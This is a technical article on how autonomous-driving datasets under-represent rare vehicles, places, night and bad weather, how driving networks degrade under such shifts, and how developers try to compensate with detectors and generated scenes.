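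A dataset can also cover many places but take much of its footage from a few. CROWD includes 10,538 towns and cities, but 1% of them supply 69% of the hours, and just over half have only one stretch of video. Africa accounts for 59 of the dataset's countries and territories but only 3% of its hours. Half of the clips in NVIDIA's Physical AI dataset come from the United States, and NVIDIA lists 45,673 clips from Germany but only 954 from Bulgaria. The company lists rain, snow and fog among the conditions but doesn't say what share of the dataset each makes up.

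Night driving and bad weather usually make up a small share of the datasets that publish a breakdown. In CROWD, 86% of the videos show only daytime driving and 11% only night. In the training set of *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), about 70% of the images show ordinary motorway driving, 11% night and 4% rain. The team kept this imbalance to study how models fail when a condition is rare.

Lighting is easy to balance if a team plans for it. For *DrivIng* (2026), researchers drove the same 18-kilometre route by day, at dusk and at night, and recorded similar amounts in each condition (38.5, 33.7 and 32.8 minutes). However, the dataset covers only the roads and surroundings along that route.

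Vehicle types are even more uneven. Mostipak, in *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, counted 493,322 labels for cars in nuScenes, 1,072 for pushchairs and 49 for ambulances. Mostipak works for Voxel51, which sells software for searching such data, but anyone can repeat the count. The 49 labels cover fewer than 49 ambulances, because annotators labelled each scene twice a second. A vehicle that stays in view for a whole 20-second scene has about 40 labels, so all 49 could belong to two ambulances.

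Researchers at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University searched 11 existing datasets for 90 rare classes, including boat trailers (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026, *SearchAD*). Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of 344,966 images. Of the training images that show caravans, 76% come from a single dataset of traffic-sign photographs. A network trained on them might also learn a shortcut by associating caravans with that dataset's cameras or roads.

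A vehicle type can remain rare in a dataset even when a team looks for more examples. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a system for identifying vehicles on a street in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its builders combined an existing photo collection with images from the web and local footage. Cars and SUVs still made up 86% of the 16,581 images, while large vans made up 0.6% and commercial trucks 0.5%. One of the test sets had only nine large vans and ten trucks, so a single mistake in either class would change the accuracy for that class by at least ten percentage points.

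These are mostly research datasets, and a company that collects data from a million customers' cars surely has more examples of trailers and snow. But those examples are probably still a small share of its data, because the cars spend most of their time on ordinary roads in ordinary conditions.

### Where the gaps come from

Fleets record only the places where they drive. Most of WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of difficult situations, comes from three cities, which Xu and colleagues don't name. They use the remaining cities only in the test set, so the test includes places that are missing from the training data. Data from volunteers can also be concentrated. In *BATON* (2026), a dataset about drivers handing control to a driver-assistance system and taking it back, five of the 150 volunteers supply 31% of the hours. If none of the five lives on a street with sloping driveways, the dataset may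 have very few of them.

The dashcam footage behind *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) covers 28 countries, but drivers recorded it between June and December, so it has no January or February snow. Night driving is scarce in some datasets, but in *BATON* it makes up 58% of the hours with a known time and place. The share of night driving therefore depends heavily on who is driving, and a developer can't assume that another fleet's figure applies to its own.

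Cameras also record less detail at night. In low light, a camera must either expose each image for longer or amplify a weak signal. Longer exposure blurs nearby objects, because a car at 40 km/h moves 37 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. Amplification adds noise. A dark van in an unlit driveway may therefore be impossible to recognise. Triggers and log searches will tend to miss it, and so may a person labelling the clip, so night driving yields fewer usable examples than its hours would imply. Lidar supplies its own light and can still measure the van's shape, but it is poorly suited to detecting whether the reversing lamps are on.

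Even when a fleet has recorded a rare case clearly, someone has to label it. Embacher and colleagues had annotators inspect all 423,798 images in their collection at more than a minute each, which adds up to over 7,000 hours. The project took eight months. Most teams label a small selection instead. For NVIDIA's *CASCADE*, staff picked about 2,000 eventful clips and used them to train a classifier, which then selected some 30,000 candidates from the roughly 300,000 clips in the Physical AI dataset. Annotators labelled 2,066 clips in detail, less than 1% of the total. Like a trigger, the classifier is more likely to select events similar to those it was trained on.

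Filtering can remove whole situations from a dataset. Alam and colleagues wanted CROWD to show routine city driving, so they left out rural roads, large car parks, long stops and footage dominated by near misses. Those rules suit their purpose, but a clip in which a car backs out and forces the driver to brake hard might count as a near miss. A developer who used CROWD for the driveway scenario would then have mainly the milder cases.

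Filtering for difficult events also has drawbacks. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* reports that straight driving and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, which is a good reason to select more interesting ones. But its own thousand rare scenarios took two years to record. Embacher and colleagues warn that selecting scenes in advance can also discard the most challenging examples, and that restoring them later means labelling them again for every class.

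### Covering every pair of conditions

Waiting for all 2,400 combinations to occur is impractical. Software testers have long faced a similar problem with programs that have many settings, and they often use pairwise coverage to solve it. They choose tests so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor, which doesn't require testing every full combination.

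The driveway list contains 255 such pairs, from "van, fog" to "night without street lamps, level driveway". One case covers ten of them at once, because five values can be paired in ten ways. At least 50 cases are necessary, since each of the ten vehicles has to appear in each of the five weather and surface states. With a careful choice of the other values, 50 are also enough. For the pickup with a boat, the five cases could be:

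| Weather and surface | Light | Part hidden | Driveway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Daylight | None | Level |
| Wet | Night with street lamps | Less than half | Sloping down |
| Heavy rain | Dusk or dawn | All until it moves | Climbing |
| Snow or ice | Night without street lamps | More than half | Level |
| Fog | Daylight | None | Sloping down |

Arranging the values in suitable orders for the other nine vehicles covers the remaining pairs. At five minutes a run, a team on a test track could stage all 50 cases in just over four hours, while the full 2,400 would take 200 hours.

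Using fewer cases leaves some combinations of three values untested. Those five cases include the pickup in snow and the pickup in daylight, but none has the pickup in snow in daylight. The driveway list contains 1,198 combinations of three values, and 50 cases can cover at most 500 of them. Covering all of them would take at least 200 cases.

Some failures may depend on a combination of vehicle type, lighting and road condition. If a pickup is towing a boat that hides its reversing lamps, their reflection on a wet road at night might be the only visible sign that the driver has selected reverse. A network could handle the boat on dry roads, the boat at night and other vehicles on wet roads, and still fail when the boat is on a wet road at night.

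Pairwise coverage also works better for ordinary software than for a neural network. If a program crashes whenever two settings are combined, a single test will usually find the fault. A network may recognise one boat in the fog and miss the next, so one passed test is weak evidence, and one clip of each pair is far too little for training. The 50 cases are more useful as a checklist, with many different vehicles and driveways for each case. Developers should add three-way combinations where there is a physical reason to expect problems.

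### How the list of factors determines the result

The 5,000 invented clips from the start of this section can have very different coverage, depending on what the developer counts.

*Illustration only: averages under the same assumptions as before.*

| What the developer counts | Possible | Present | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 255 | 248 | 97% |
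| Vehicle, light and weather together | 200 | 149 | 75% |
| All five factors together | 2,400 | 886 | 37% |
| All five, plus whether anyone is at the wheel | 4,800 | 886 | 18% |

The last row adds a factor for whether the vehicle has a driver, and assumes that every clip shows a vehicle with one. This halves the coverage, because the number of possible combinations doubles and the data contains none of the new ones. Without this factor, the developer could collect all 2,400 combinations and report 100% coverage, but have no example of an empty car rolling down a drive after its handbrake failed.

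A coverage figure therefore means little unless the developer publishes the list behind it, and it provides no evidence about anything the list omits. For example, a list of pedestrian types with no entry for carried objects wouldn't have shown that Motional's data lacked people with surfboards.

Developers choose their lists of attributes for particular purposes. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA selected about 3.1 million clips for a model that generates video, matching them to a target mix of regions, traffic, speeds, manoeuvres, road types, weather and light. The attributes it names don't include the types of other vehicles, so a collection could match such a target perfectly and contain no boat trailers.

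*nuCarla* (2025) shows that a dataset can balance the categories it includes and still have no examples of others. The team worried that models trained on nuScenes would do well on cars but badly on motorcycles and bicycles, so they used a simulator to create scenes with 20 of each for every 40 cars. But the simulator had no trailers, and the team left out parked vehicles, so the dataset has no examples of a pickup parked in a driveway with a boat trailer.

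How a team defines each value matters as much as which factors it chooses. CROWD counts footage as night only if street lamps or similar lights are on, and as day otherwise. Read strictly, that rule counts an unlit street at midnight as day, so the dataset's labels can't separate the two night conditions in the driveway list. Embacher and colleagues labelled an object only if less than 90% of it was hidden. That limit is reasonable for annotators, but it excludes the pickup whose rear corner is just emerging from behind a hedge.

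Missing labels can make coverage impossible to calculate. *BATON* does not record weather, so nobody can measure how much rain the dataset contains without going back to the video. In *CASCADE*, annotators noted surroundings and conditions only where these were relevant to the driving. A clip with no snow label may still have snow on the ground, so a developer who counted labels would underestimate the coverage.

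Developers should add factors to the list as failures reveal them, but each new factor with two values doubles the number of combinations. Adding ten, such as whether the lamps work, whether the boot is open and whether a child is standing nearby, would turn 2,400 combinations into almost 2.5 million. Any list short enough to use will leave out something that matters on some driveway, and the network will have to handle it without a training example.

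## What happens when conditions differ from the training data

Researchers train a driving network under one set of conditions and test it under another to measure how much worse it performs in conditions its training data lacks. Few of these experiments change only one condition, so it is often hard to tell what caused the drop in performance.

### Cars of an unfamiliar size

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained PointRCNN, a network that finds cars in lidar data and draws a 3D box around each one, on the German KITTI dataset. They tested it on Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A box counted as correct if the volume it shared with the true box was more than 70% of the volume the two covered together. The network scored 12.3 out of 100 on cars that were moderately difficult to detect, compared with 67.9 when it was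 trained on Waymo's data.

The German-trained network found most of the American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. When the team corrected each box to the car's true dimensions, without changing its centre or direction, the score rose from 12.3 to 63.0. At the time, the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about five metres long, while Germany's was a hatchback of about four metres. A lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so the network has to estimate the rest from the cars it trained on.

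Underestimating a vehicle's length could cause a collision in a driveway. If the network draws a four-metre box around a five-metre pickup and centres it correctly, the box is half a metre short at each end. A car following a path planned to clear the pickup's tail by 40 centimetres would hit it.

To reduce the error, Wang and colleagues resized the cars in the German data to match the American average and trained the network a little further, which raised the score to 49.4. Further training on just ten labelled Waymo scenes raised it to 55.3. Adding the average size difference to every predicted box barely helped, giving a score of 13.1, because the network had already stretched some boxes to fit the longer cars and the correction made them too large.

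Differences other than size can cause most of the lost accuracy. A network trained on data from Palo Alto scored 34.6 points lower on KITTI than one trained on KITTI, and using true dimensions recovered only 15.1 of those points. The datasets also use different lidars. *GBlobs* (2025) lists about 160,000 points per scan for Waymo and 25,000 for nuScenes, and attributes detectors' dependence on their training data to such differences. *AutoExpert* (2025) gives the same explanation for a detector that did very badly on nuScenes after training on Argoverse 2, another American dataset. A developer who fits a new lidar may therefore lose accuracy on streets the network already handles well.

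Camera-based detectors can also perform poorly in conditions unlike their training data. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) took a detector trained on nuScenes, where the camera sits 1.51 metres above the ground, and tested it on images from a robot with its camera at 0.75 metres. Accuracy was very low, though the surroundings differed as well as the camera height.

### New streets and new cities

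Many published driving scores come from streets the model trained on. NAVSIM is a standard benchmark of recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. It scores a planned path out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene.

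The researchers divided the data again so that no street appeared in both the training and test sets. They trained one version of each planner on the original training set and another on the new one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither set. The original training set usually included the street in the scene, recorded on another drive, while the new set never did.

| Planner | Input | Original training set | New training set | Loss |
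|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion only | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so its 1.5-point loss gives a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from other differences between the training sets. The rest seems to come from remembering places. DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points at the 6,769 scenes where a training drive had passed, but by only 0.7 at the other 1,172. The version trained on those streets could even predict the layout of road that no sensor could detect.

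Most of the drop in score comes from complete failures. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 5.4% of scenes when trained on the original set and 10.6% when trained on the new one, while its average in the remaining scenes fell by 1.4 points. An engineer who watched a few ordinary drives in a new district might therefore not notice a problem.

Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the original training data. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser then scored about 11 points lower in Pittsburgh and less than one point lower in the other cities. Another team had earlier found no loss when DrivoR was trained without Pittsburgh, but part of that test used artificially re-rendered scenes. Both results may be right, since a model's memory of a street could be less useful when the images no longer match it.

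Memorizing streets is useful for a robotaxi company as long as its cars stay on them. A model that has passed a driveway a hundred times may have learned that there is a gap in the hedge. But its score on those streets shouldn't be used to predict how well it will drive in the next city.

Moving to another country changes much more. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested them in Boston. They scored 10.2 out of 100 for object detection, compared with 16.5 for models trained on the whole dataset, and 43.5 out of 100 for the accuracy of the predicted road layout, compared with 76.0. The share of planned paths that led to a collision was only slightly higher, at 0.44% compared with 0.37%. The Singapore models had less than half as much training data, and the full dataset probably included the same Boston streets, so these figures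 overstate the effect of the move. The collision figures may understate it, because continuing straight ahead is often safe in an open-loop test even if perception is poor.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) isolates the change in driving behaviour from perception errors by testing models in a closed-loop simulator that gives them the exact positions of roads and vehicles. A model trained on 3,200 recorded scenarios from Boston reached its goal in 42% of runs in Singapore, compared with 55% for a model trained on the same number of scenarios from Singapore. Both figures are low partly because the simulator is restrictive. Even recorded human drives, once converted to its format, reached the goal only 88% of the time.

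When the model trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, its most common failure was leaving the road, which happened in 36% of runs. Collisions occurred in about 4%. A model trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, kept left when tested in Boston and caused a head-on crash within four seconds.

The team removed most of these failures without recording any drivers in the new city. They used self-play, in which the model controlled every car at once on a map of Singapore and was rewarded for reaching its goal without crashing or leaving the road. This raised the success rate to between 87% and 94%. Self-play on a map of Boston helped much less in Singapore.

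*TerraZero* (2026) reports a more surprising result. A model trained by self-play only on maps with right-hand traffic scored 0.747 for realistic driving in Singapore, while one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The first model had learned to follow whatever lanes it was in. It had never imitated human drivers, whereas the Boston model began with recordings of people keeping right and lost reward whenever its driving differed greatly from theirs. That may explain why only the Boston model had to unlearn a habit of keeping right.

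*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) examined the use of mirrored American footage to teach a camera-based model to drive on the left. It found that mirrored footage alone led the network to misread scenes, but was useful preparation for training on real left-hand driving.

### Night, fog, rain and snow

The *Adverse Conditions Dataset*, presented in *ACDC* (2021), helps isolate the effect of weather by pairing each image taken in adverse conditions with a view of roughly the same spot in clear conditions. It has about a thousand images each of night, fog, rain and snow. There was a need for such images: *ACDC* checked 10,000 labelled images from BDD100K and found only 1,346 that showed any of these four conditions.

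According to *BTSeg* (2023), however, the original labels covered only the images taken in bad conditions. Researchers could measure how well a network did in fog, but not how much accuracy it had lost compared with the same street on a clear day. *BTSeg* also uses a test set of 922 images that includes combinations such as rain at night, which separate tests of rain and darkness leave out.

Recent experiments often add weather with software, which keeps the rest of the scene the same. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) altered nuScenes images at a severe setting and measured how often each planner's path led to a collision.

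| Planner | Original images | Fog | Snow | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61% | 5.38% | 6.58% | 2.42% |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.97% | 0.33% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% | 0.12% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.53% | 0.26% |

Performance dropped most in snow for all five planners. UniAD's collision rate more than tripled in snow but hardly changed in fog, while ST-P3's more than tripled in both. A single figure for "bad weather" would hide these differences.

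The smallest changes may be due to chance. If the team used the standard nuScenes test set of about 6,000 samples, the rise in DistillDrive's collision rate from 0.07% to 0.12% is about three extra collisions. The tests are also open-loop, and the weather affects only the images. Real snow hides kerbs, lengthens stopping distances and makes people drive differently. However, the severe setting may be worse than most snow a car would drive in.

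Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *RoCA* that darkening the images barely changed the collision rate of the planner SparseDrive, from 0.14% to 0.145%, while motion blur raised it to 0.37%. The comparison is rough, because the planner's path error was lower on dark images than on normal ones, which suggests that the team scored the two tests differently. The blur result matters for night driving because cameras need longer exposures in low light, which makes motion blur worse. A test that only darkens the images leaves out this blur and the glare of headlights.

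### Unusual angles

Even a familiar vehicle can be hard to recognise from an unfamiliar angle. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated 3D computer models of objects that image classifiers recognised easily in their usual position. The classifiers got 97% of the possible poses wrong. Different networks often made the same errors. Of the poses that fooled one classifier, 99.4% fooled a second and 75.5% fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different images.

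The 97% figure doesn't measure how often classifiers fail in traffic, because most of the possible poses show a vehicle upside down or from below. The classifiers are also old, and newer ones have trained on far more images. But some of the rare poses occur on roads. A van can lie on its side after a crash, and a boat trailer can swing to a right angle behind a reversing pickup.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

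Many of these losses come from shortcuts. PointRCNN relied on the usual length of a German car, and the NAVSIM planners relied on the look of a particular street.

A network can learn when to go at a traffic signal by copying nearby cars instead of detecting the light, which is only a few pixels wide at a distance. Suppose that in 98% of training clips, the cars alongside start moving when the recording car's light turns green. A network that copies them will be right 98% of the time. But it will also start moving when the next lane gets a green arrow and the car's own light is still red.

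In imitation learning, causal confusion occurs when a model learns what accompanied the driver's action instead of what caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving a model more information can therefore make it drive worse. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the classic example. A camera inside the car films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, when the light is on, the driver is usually still braking a moment later, so the model learns to brake when it sees the light. When the model drives, the light stays off until something else makes the car brake, so the model would be safer with the dashboard covered.

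A model trained to imitate human drivers can learn to base its actions on the car's current speed instead of on the traffic around it. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the camera records ten frames a second, the recording has about 300 frames of standing still and one in which the car starts to move. A model that always repeats its last action is right in all but one of these frames, but it will never set off. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls this the inertia problem.

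More recordings of the same kind won't necessarily help, because the false cue predicts the answer in those too. De Haan and colleagues proposed intervening instead. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that their method first trains a model for each possible set of causes, then finds the right set by letting the models act or by asking an expert what to do. The number of possible sets makes this difficult, since twenty input features have more than a million subsets.

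Developers also have simpler tools. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), the ChauffeurNet system randomly hid the car's past motion during training so the network couldn't depend on it. Other developers use reinforcement learning, where a model that never sets off gets a poor score. For the driveway, engineers could replay one scene several times, changing only the self-driving car's speed in the moments before the hatchback moves. If the network predicts the hatchback's move only when the self-driving car is slowing down, it has learned the wrong cue.

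### How small errors build up

A shortcut learned in training or an unfamiliar street may cause only a slight error at first, but in closed-loop driving that error can make the car drift away from the positions in its training data.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second, each with a probability ε of taking it into unfamiliar territory, and that it never recovers. After t decisions, the probability that it has gone wrong is

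1 − (1 − ε)^t

If ε is 0.001, the car makes an error in 26% of 30-second drives, and on average it makes 41 of its 300 decisions in unfamiliar situations. If the car recovered immediately from every error, that average would be 0.3. Without immediate recovery, and when ε is small, the average grows roughly with the square of the length of the drive, because a longer drive has more chances for an error and more time left after one.

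If snow triples ε to 0.003, the car goes wrong in 59% of drives and makes an average of 103 decisions per drive in unfamiliar territory. An open-loop test would show an error rate of only 0.3% per decision. The figures for whole drives are a worst case, because real cars recover from many small errors, especially if their training included recoveries.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

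A network's confidence sometimes falls when conditions are unfamiliar, which is helpful but not reliable. Fang and colleagues explain that dense fog or sensor noise tends to flatten a network's output, so that no answer stands out. But they also warn that a confident answer isn't necessarily correct. The reason is the way networks calculate confidence.

Take a network that decides whether a car in a driveway is reversing. It adds up the evidence into a score s and converts the score to a probability:

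p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A network that judges whether a vehicle is reversing computes a score and converts it to a probability. The probability measures how far the score is from the boundary between the two answers, not how similar the image is to the network's training images. A score of 2 gives 88%, a score of 4 gives 98% and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. If bright white patches raise the score, very bright ones raise it further. Low sun on the chrome bumper of an unfamiliar pickup could produce a stronger signal than any reversing lamp in the training data, and the network would then give a probability close to 100% that the pickup was reversing.

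When a network chooses among more than two answers, the probabilities still have to add up to 100%. A network trained to recognise only cars, lorries and cyclists has to divide all its confidence among those three when a loose horse appears. Training makes this worse because it rewards the network for giving the correct answer a probability close to 100% on the training examples, and never tests its confidence on anything else.

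An empty car rolling down a sloping driveway is a harder case. In the training data, nearly every empty car with its lights off stayed where it was, so the network would confidently predict that this one will too, a reasonable prediction given that data.

### Noticing unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector is a separate check for unfamiliar input. The simplest kind raises an alarm when the network's confidence is low, so it misses errors the network makes with high confidence. A better kind measures how far the network's internal values are from the nearest ones produced by training scenes.

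Yasarla and colleagues use a version of this. Their system stores 7,168 reference points, learned from the training data, each with a matching path. In a new scene, it predicts a path from the most similar reference points and calculates an uncertainty. With a single reference point, and leaving out a small term for noise, the formula is

uncertainty = 1 − k²

where k is the similarity between the new scene and the reference point, from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.95 gives an uncertainty of about 0.1, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96. Unlike the probability in the previous section, this number rises as a scene gets further from the training data.

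The team used the uncertainty to choose which scenes to train on in a new city. SparseDrive, trained in Singapore, had a collision rate of 0.175% in Boston after further training on a random 15% of the Boston data. When it was trained on the most uncertain 15% instead, the rate was 0.126%. The two teams' uncertainty measures may capture different things, which could explain why NVIDIA instead found that uncertain clips helped less than random ones. A model can be uncertain because a scene is unfamiliar or because several actions are equally good, and only the first is a reason to add data.

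Engineers can also use an ensemble to tell unfamiliar situations from familiar ones that are hard to call. They train several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and compare their answers. Suppose five networks put the probability that a hatchback will reverse at 90%, 80%, 10%, 30% and 90%. The average is 60%, but the disagreement suggests that none of them has learned this situation properly. If all five answered 60%, the situation would more likely be familiar but hard to call. However, five networks need about five times the computing power, and if they trained on the same data, they may all have learned the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer.

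False alarms are a serious problem for any detector that flags unfamiliar conditions. Researchers often set the threshold so that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar examples, then measure how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5%, the car checks ten frames a second, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In an hour, the detector would correctly flag three or four frames and wrongly flag about 1,800.

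Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many false alarms, but fewer than one might expect, because consecutive frames look alike and tend to trigger the same mistake. It would also delay the response. At 40 km/h, a car travels more than five metres in the half-second it takes to check five frames.

Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless. An alarm that detects them might go off at a house painted bright pink but would miss an empty parked car that is about to roll, because until it moves it looks exactly like thousands of other parked cars. A better check for that case is to compare the network's prediction with what happens next. The network predicts that the car will stay still, so the first few centimetres of movement are a sign that something is wrong.

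### How much of the loss developers can recover

A car's network can also be adjusted while the car drives. Fang and colleagues adjust about 0.1% of the network's parameters after each frame, which takes 20 milliseconds on average. The adjustments are meant to make perception more decisive and to bring the path planned from the previous frame closer to the path the car actually took. The system rejects any adjustment that moves those two paths further apart. Across six planners, this method removed on average 23% of the increase in collisions caused by fog, 20% of that caused by snow and 32% of that caused by changed brightness.

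A human drove the car in these tests, so its recorded motion was independent evidence of where it should have gone. When the network is driving, the car goes roughly where the network planned, so a bad plan would match the car's motion nearly as well as a good one, and the system would have much less to learn from. The team shows a simulated drive in which the adapted car avoided a sideswipe, but it would take many such drives to establish whether the adaptation works when the network is driving.

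Broader training data is a more dependable remedy. *UniFlow* (2025) trained a network to estimate motion from lidar points and found that combining several datasets improved results on both those datasets and unfamiliar ones. Such gains are harder to achieve in object detection, perhaps because datasets define their categories differently. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that varied locations matter more than the amount of data when a model that identifies complex traffic scenes is used in new settings. Li Auto's result on new combinations also suggests that broader data helps, since its model could combine only skills already present in its data.

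Better models also help. In the NAVSIM experiment, DrivoR scored 89.7 after training that excluded the test streets, while DiffusionDrive scored 87.5 after training that included most of them, so the choice of planner mattered more than training on the test streets. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues cite the British company Wayve, whose large driving model has handled new cities without local training when they resembled cities in its training data. They add that cities with very different traffic still require local recordings.

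The case for extra sensors is strong in principle, because lidar works in the dark and radar waves pass through fog and falling snow much better than light does. But extra sensors don't protect a network from every kind of change. PointRCNN used only lidar and still lost most of its accuracy between Germany and the United States. DiffusionDrive used both lidar and cameras and lost more performance on new streets than the two camera-only planners, although the planners differ in too many other ways to attribute the larger loss to lidar.

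A network also has to learn when to rely on each sensor. If it was trained almost entirely in clear weather, when the cameras were reliable, it may keep relying on them in fog even though the radar has a better signal. To measure how much the radar helps, a developer would need to train the same planner with and without it, then test both versions on real foggy streets that neither was trained on.

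## Generated scenes and general-purpose models as substitutes for missing examples

If a developer has no recording of a pickup backing a boat out of a driveway in the snow, it can generate the scene with software. It can also build its driving system on a model that has already learned about boats, trailers and snow from images and text on the internet. Developers now do both, but they have published far more demonstrations than measurements of how well these methods work.

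### Rebuilding a recorded scene in 3D

If a fleet has one good daytime clip of a hatchback backing out of a driveway, engineers can make more training examples from it by rebuilding the scene as a 3D model and changing it. In a widely used method, 3D Gaussian splatting, software fills the scene with millions of soft-edged blobs, each with its own position, size, colour and transparency. It renders the blobs from the positions of the real cameras, compares the result with the recorded images and adjusts the blobs until the two match.

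The hatchback has its own set of blobs, so an engineer can edit it separately from the street, making it set off a second earlier or replacing it with a van from another recording. The software then renders what the cameras would capture wherever the self-driving car goes, so a planner can drive through the altered scene in closed loop.

The rebuilt scene contains only what the cameras recorded. If the hatchback was parked nose-in and the recording car passed behind it, no camera captured its bonnet. When an engineer makes the hatchback back out further and swing round, the bonnet will have holes or smears. Waymo (2026), announcing a simulator called the Waymo World Model, notes that such reconstructions break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original drive. The blobs' colours also include the day's sunlight and shadows, so it is hard to change the scene from day to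 night.

### Turning a daytime clip into a snowy night

A generative video model can fill in what the cameras missed, because it has learned from many other videos what streets and cars look like. One way to train such a model is to mix each real clip with random noise:

noisy clip = t × real clip + (1 − t) × noise

At t = 1 the clip is intact, and at t = 0 only noise remains. The network learns to estimate, from the noisy clip and some information about the scene, what change would bring the clip closer to the real one. To make a new clip, it starts from pure noise and applies the changes it estimates in many small steps. ByteDance's *UniUGP* (2025), a driving model that also predicts video, uses this method.

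To put the hatchback in a snowy night, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Software extracts what should stay the same from the daytime clip, such as the outlines of objects, the distance to each surface and the hatchback's position in every frame.
2. An engineer describes what should change, for example "night, fresh snow, one street lamp".
3. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, keeping to the outlines and following the description.
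4. The developer reuses the original labels. If the hatchback starts to move in frame 40 of the daytime clip, it should also do so in frame 40 of the snowy one.
5. Reviewers or software reject bad results, such as clips in which the hatchback disappears halfway through.

NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer tool adds variations in weather, lighting and terrain to existing scenarios, according to the company's *Into the Omniverse*.

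Reusing the labels saves a lot of work, but the recorded driver's path may be wrong for the new conditions. If a car can brake only half as hard on packed snow as on a dry road, it needs 36 metres to stop from 40 km/h instead of 21. A model trained to copy the dry-road path in snowy images would start braking 15 metres too late. Developers can avoid this by using the altered clips to train only perception, or by calculating a new path for the slippery road.

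The generator may also get the reversing lamps wrong. In daylight they can be a few pale pixels, but at night they should light up the snow behind the car. If the generator leaves them dark, the clip is still labelled "reversing", and the network learns from a scene that is rare on real streets.

### What developers have built

Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo announced the World Model on 6 February 2026. Engineers can send the simulated car down a different route, rearrange the lanes and other road users, or change the time of day or weather with a text prompt. The model produces lidar data as well as camera images. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors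 would record in the same scene. Waymo's demonstrations include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

Genie 3's training on general video partly answers the common objection that a generator can't provide more information about rare events than the fleet recordings it learned from. For example, Waymo's cars have probably never encountered an elephant, but many people have filmed one. The answer is weaker for lidar, because there are few, if any, real scans of elephants on roads to check the generated ones against. This may not matter much for an elephant, which is large and solid. Heavy snow is more of a problem, because the flakes reflect laser pulses and ordinary video doesn't show how.

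The British company Wayve published its video generator GAIA-2 in March 2025. Its developers can specify the country, weather, time of day and road layout, and the position, orientation and size of other road users, according to the *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025). In December 2025, Wayve launched GAIA-3, which has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*.

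ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International uses American crash figures to illustrate the need for Wayve's GAIA-2. There is about one crash every 535,000 miles, and 0.064% of crashes are collisions with a tree. At those rates, a fleet would drive about 836 million miles for each tree collision. The same magazine reports Wayve's claims that GAIA-3's simulated tests closely match real driving and that the company now rejects only a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. These claims would be more informative if Wayve said how close the match was and how many tests it used to reject.

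Mobileye's generator, Genario, recreates failures found by the company's search tool, Meteor, as synthetic scenes. It then varies the obstacle's shape, size and position, the road layout, the light and the weather. Mobileye says this extends real data rather than replacing it. According to a summary Merritt posted of a Tesla talk, the company has a simulator that generates the feeds from all eight cameras on a car, and uses it to add hazards and replay past failures.

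None of these accounts gives the improvement in driving on real test data. The generated collision-course scenes in *CriticalScenes* sharply reduced one planner's collisions, but only in a simulated test. WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of difficult situations, allows a weak comparison on real images. DiffusionLTF, a planner trained partly on images from the simulator CARLA, scored 7.717 out of 10, while UniPlan, a similar planner trained without CARLA data, scored 7.779. The two also trained on different real datasets, and CARLA's images look much less realistic than those of newer generators, so this isn't strong evidence against synthetic data.

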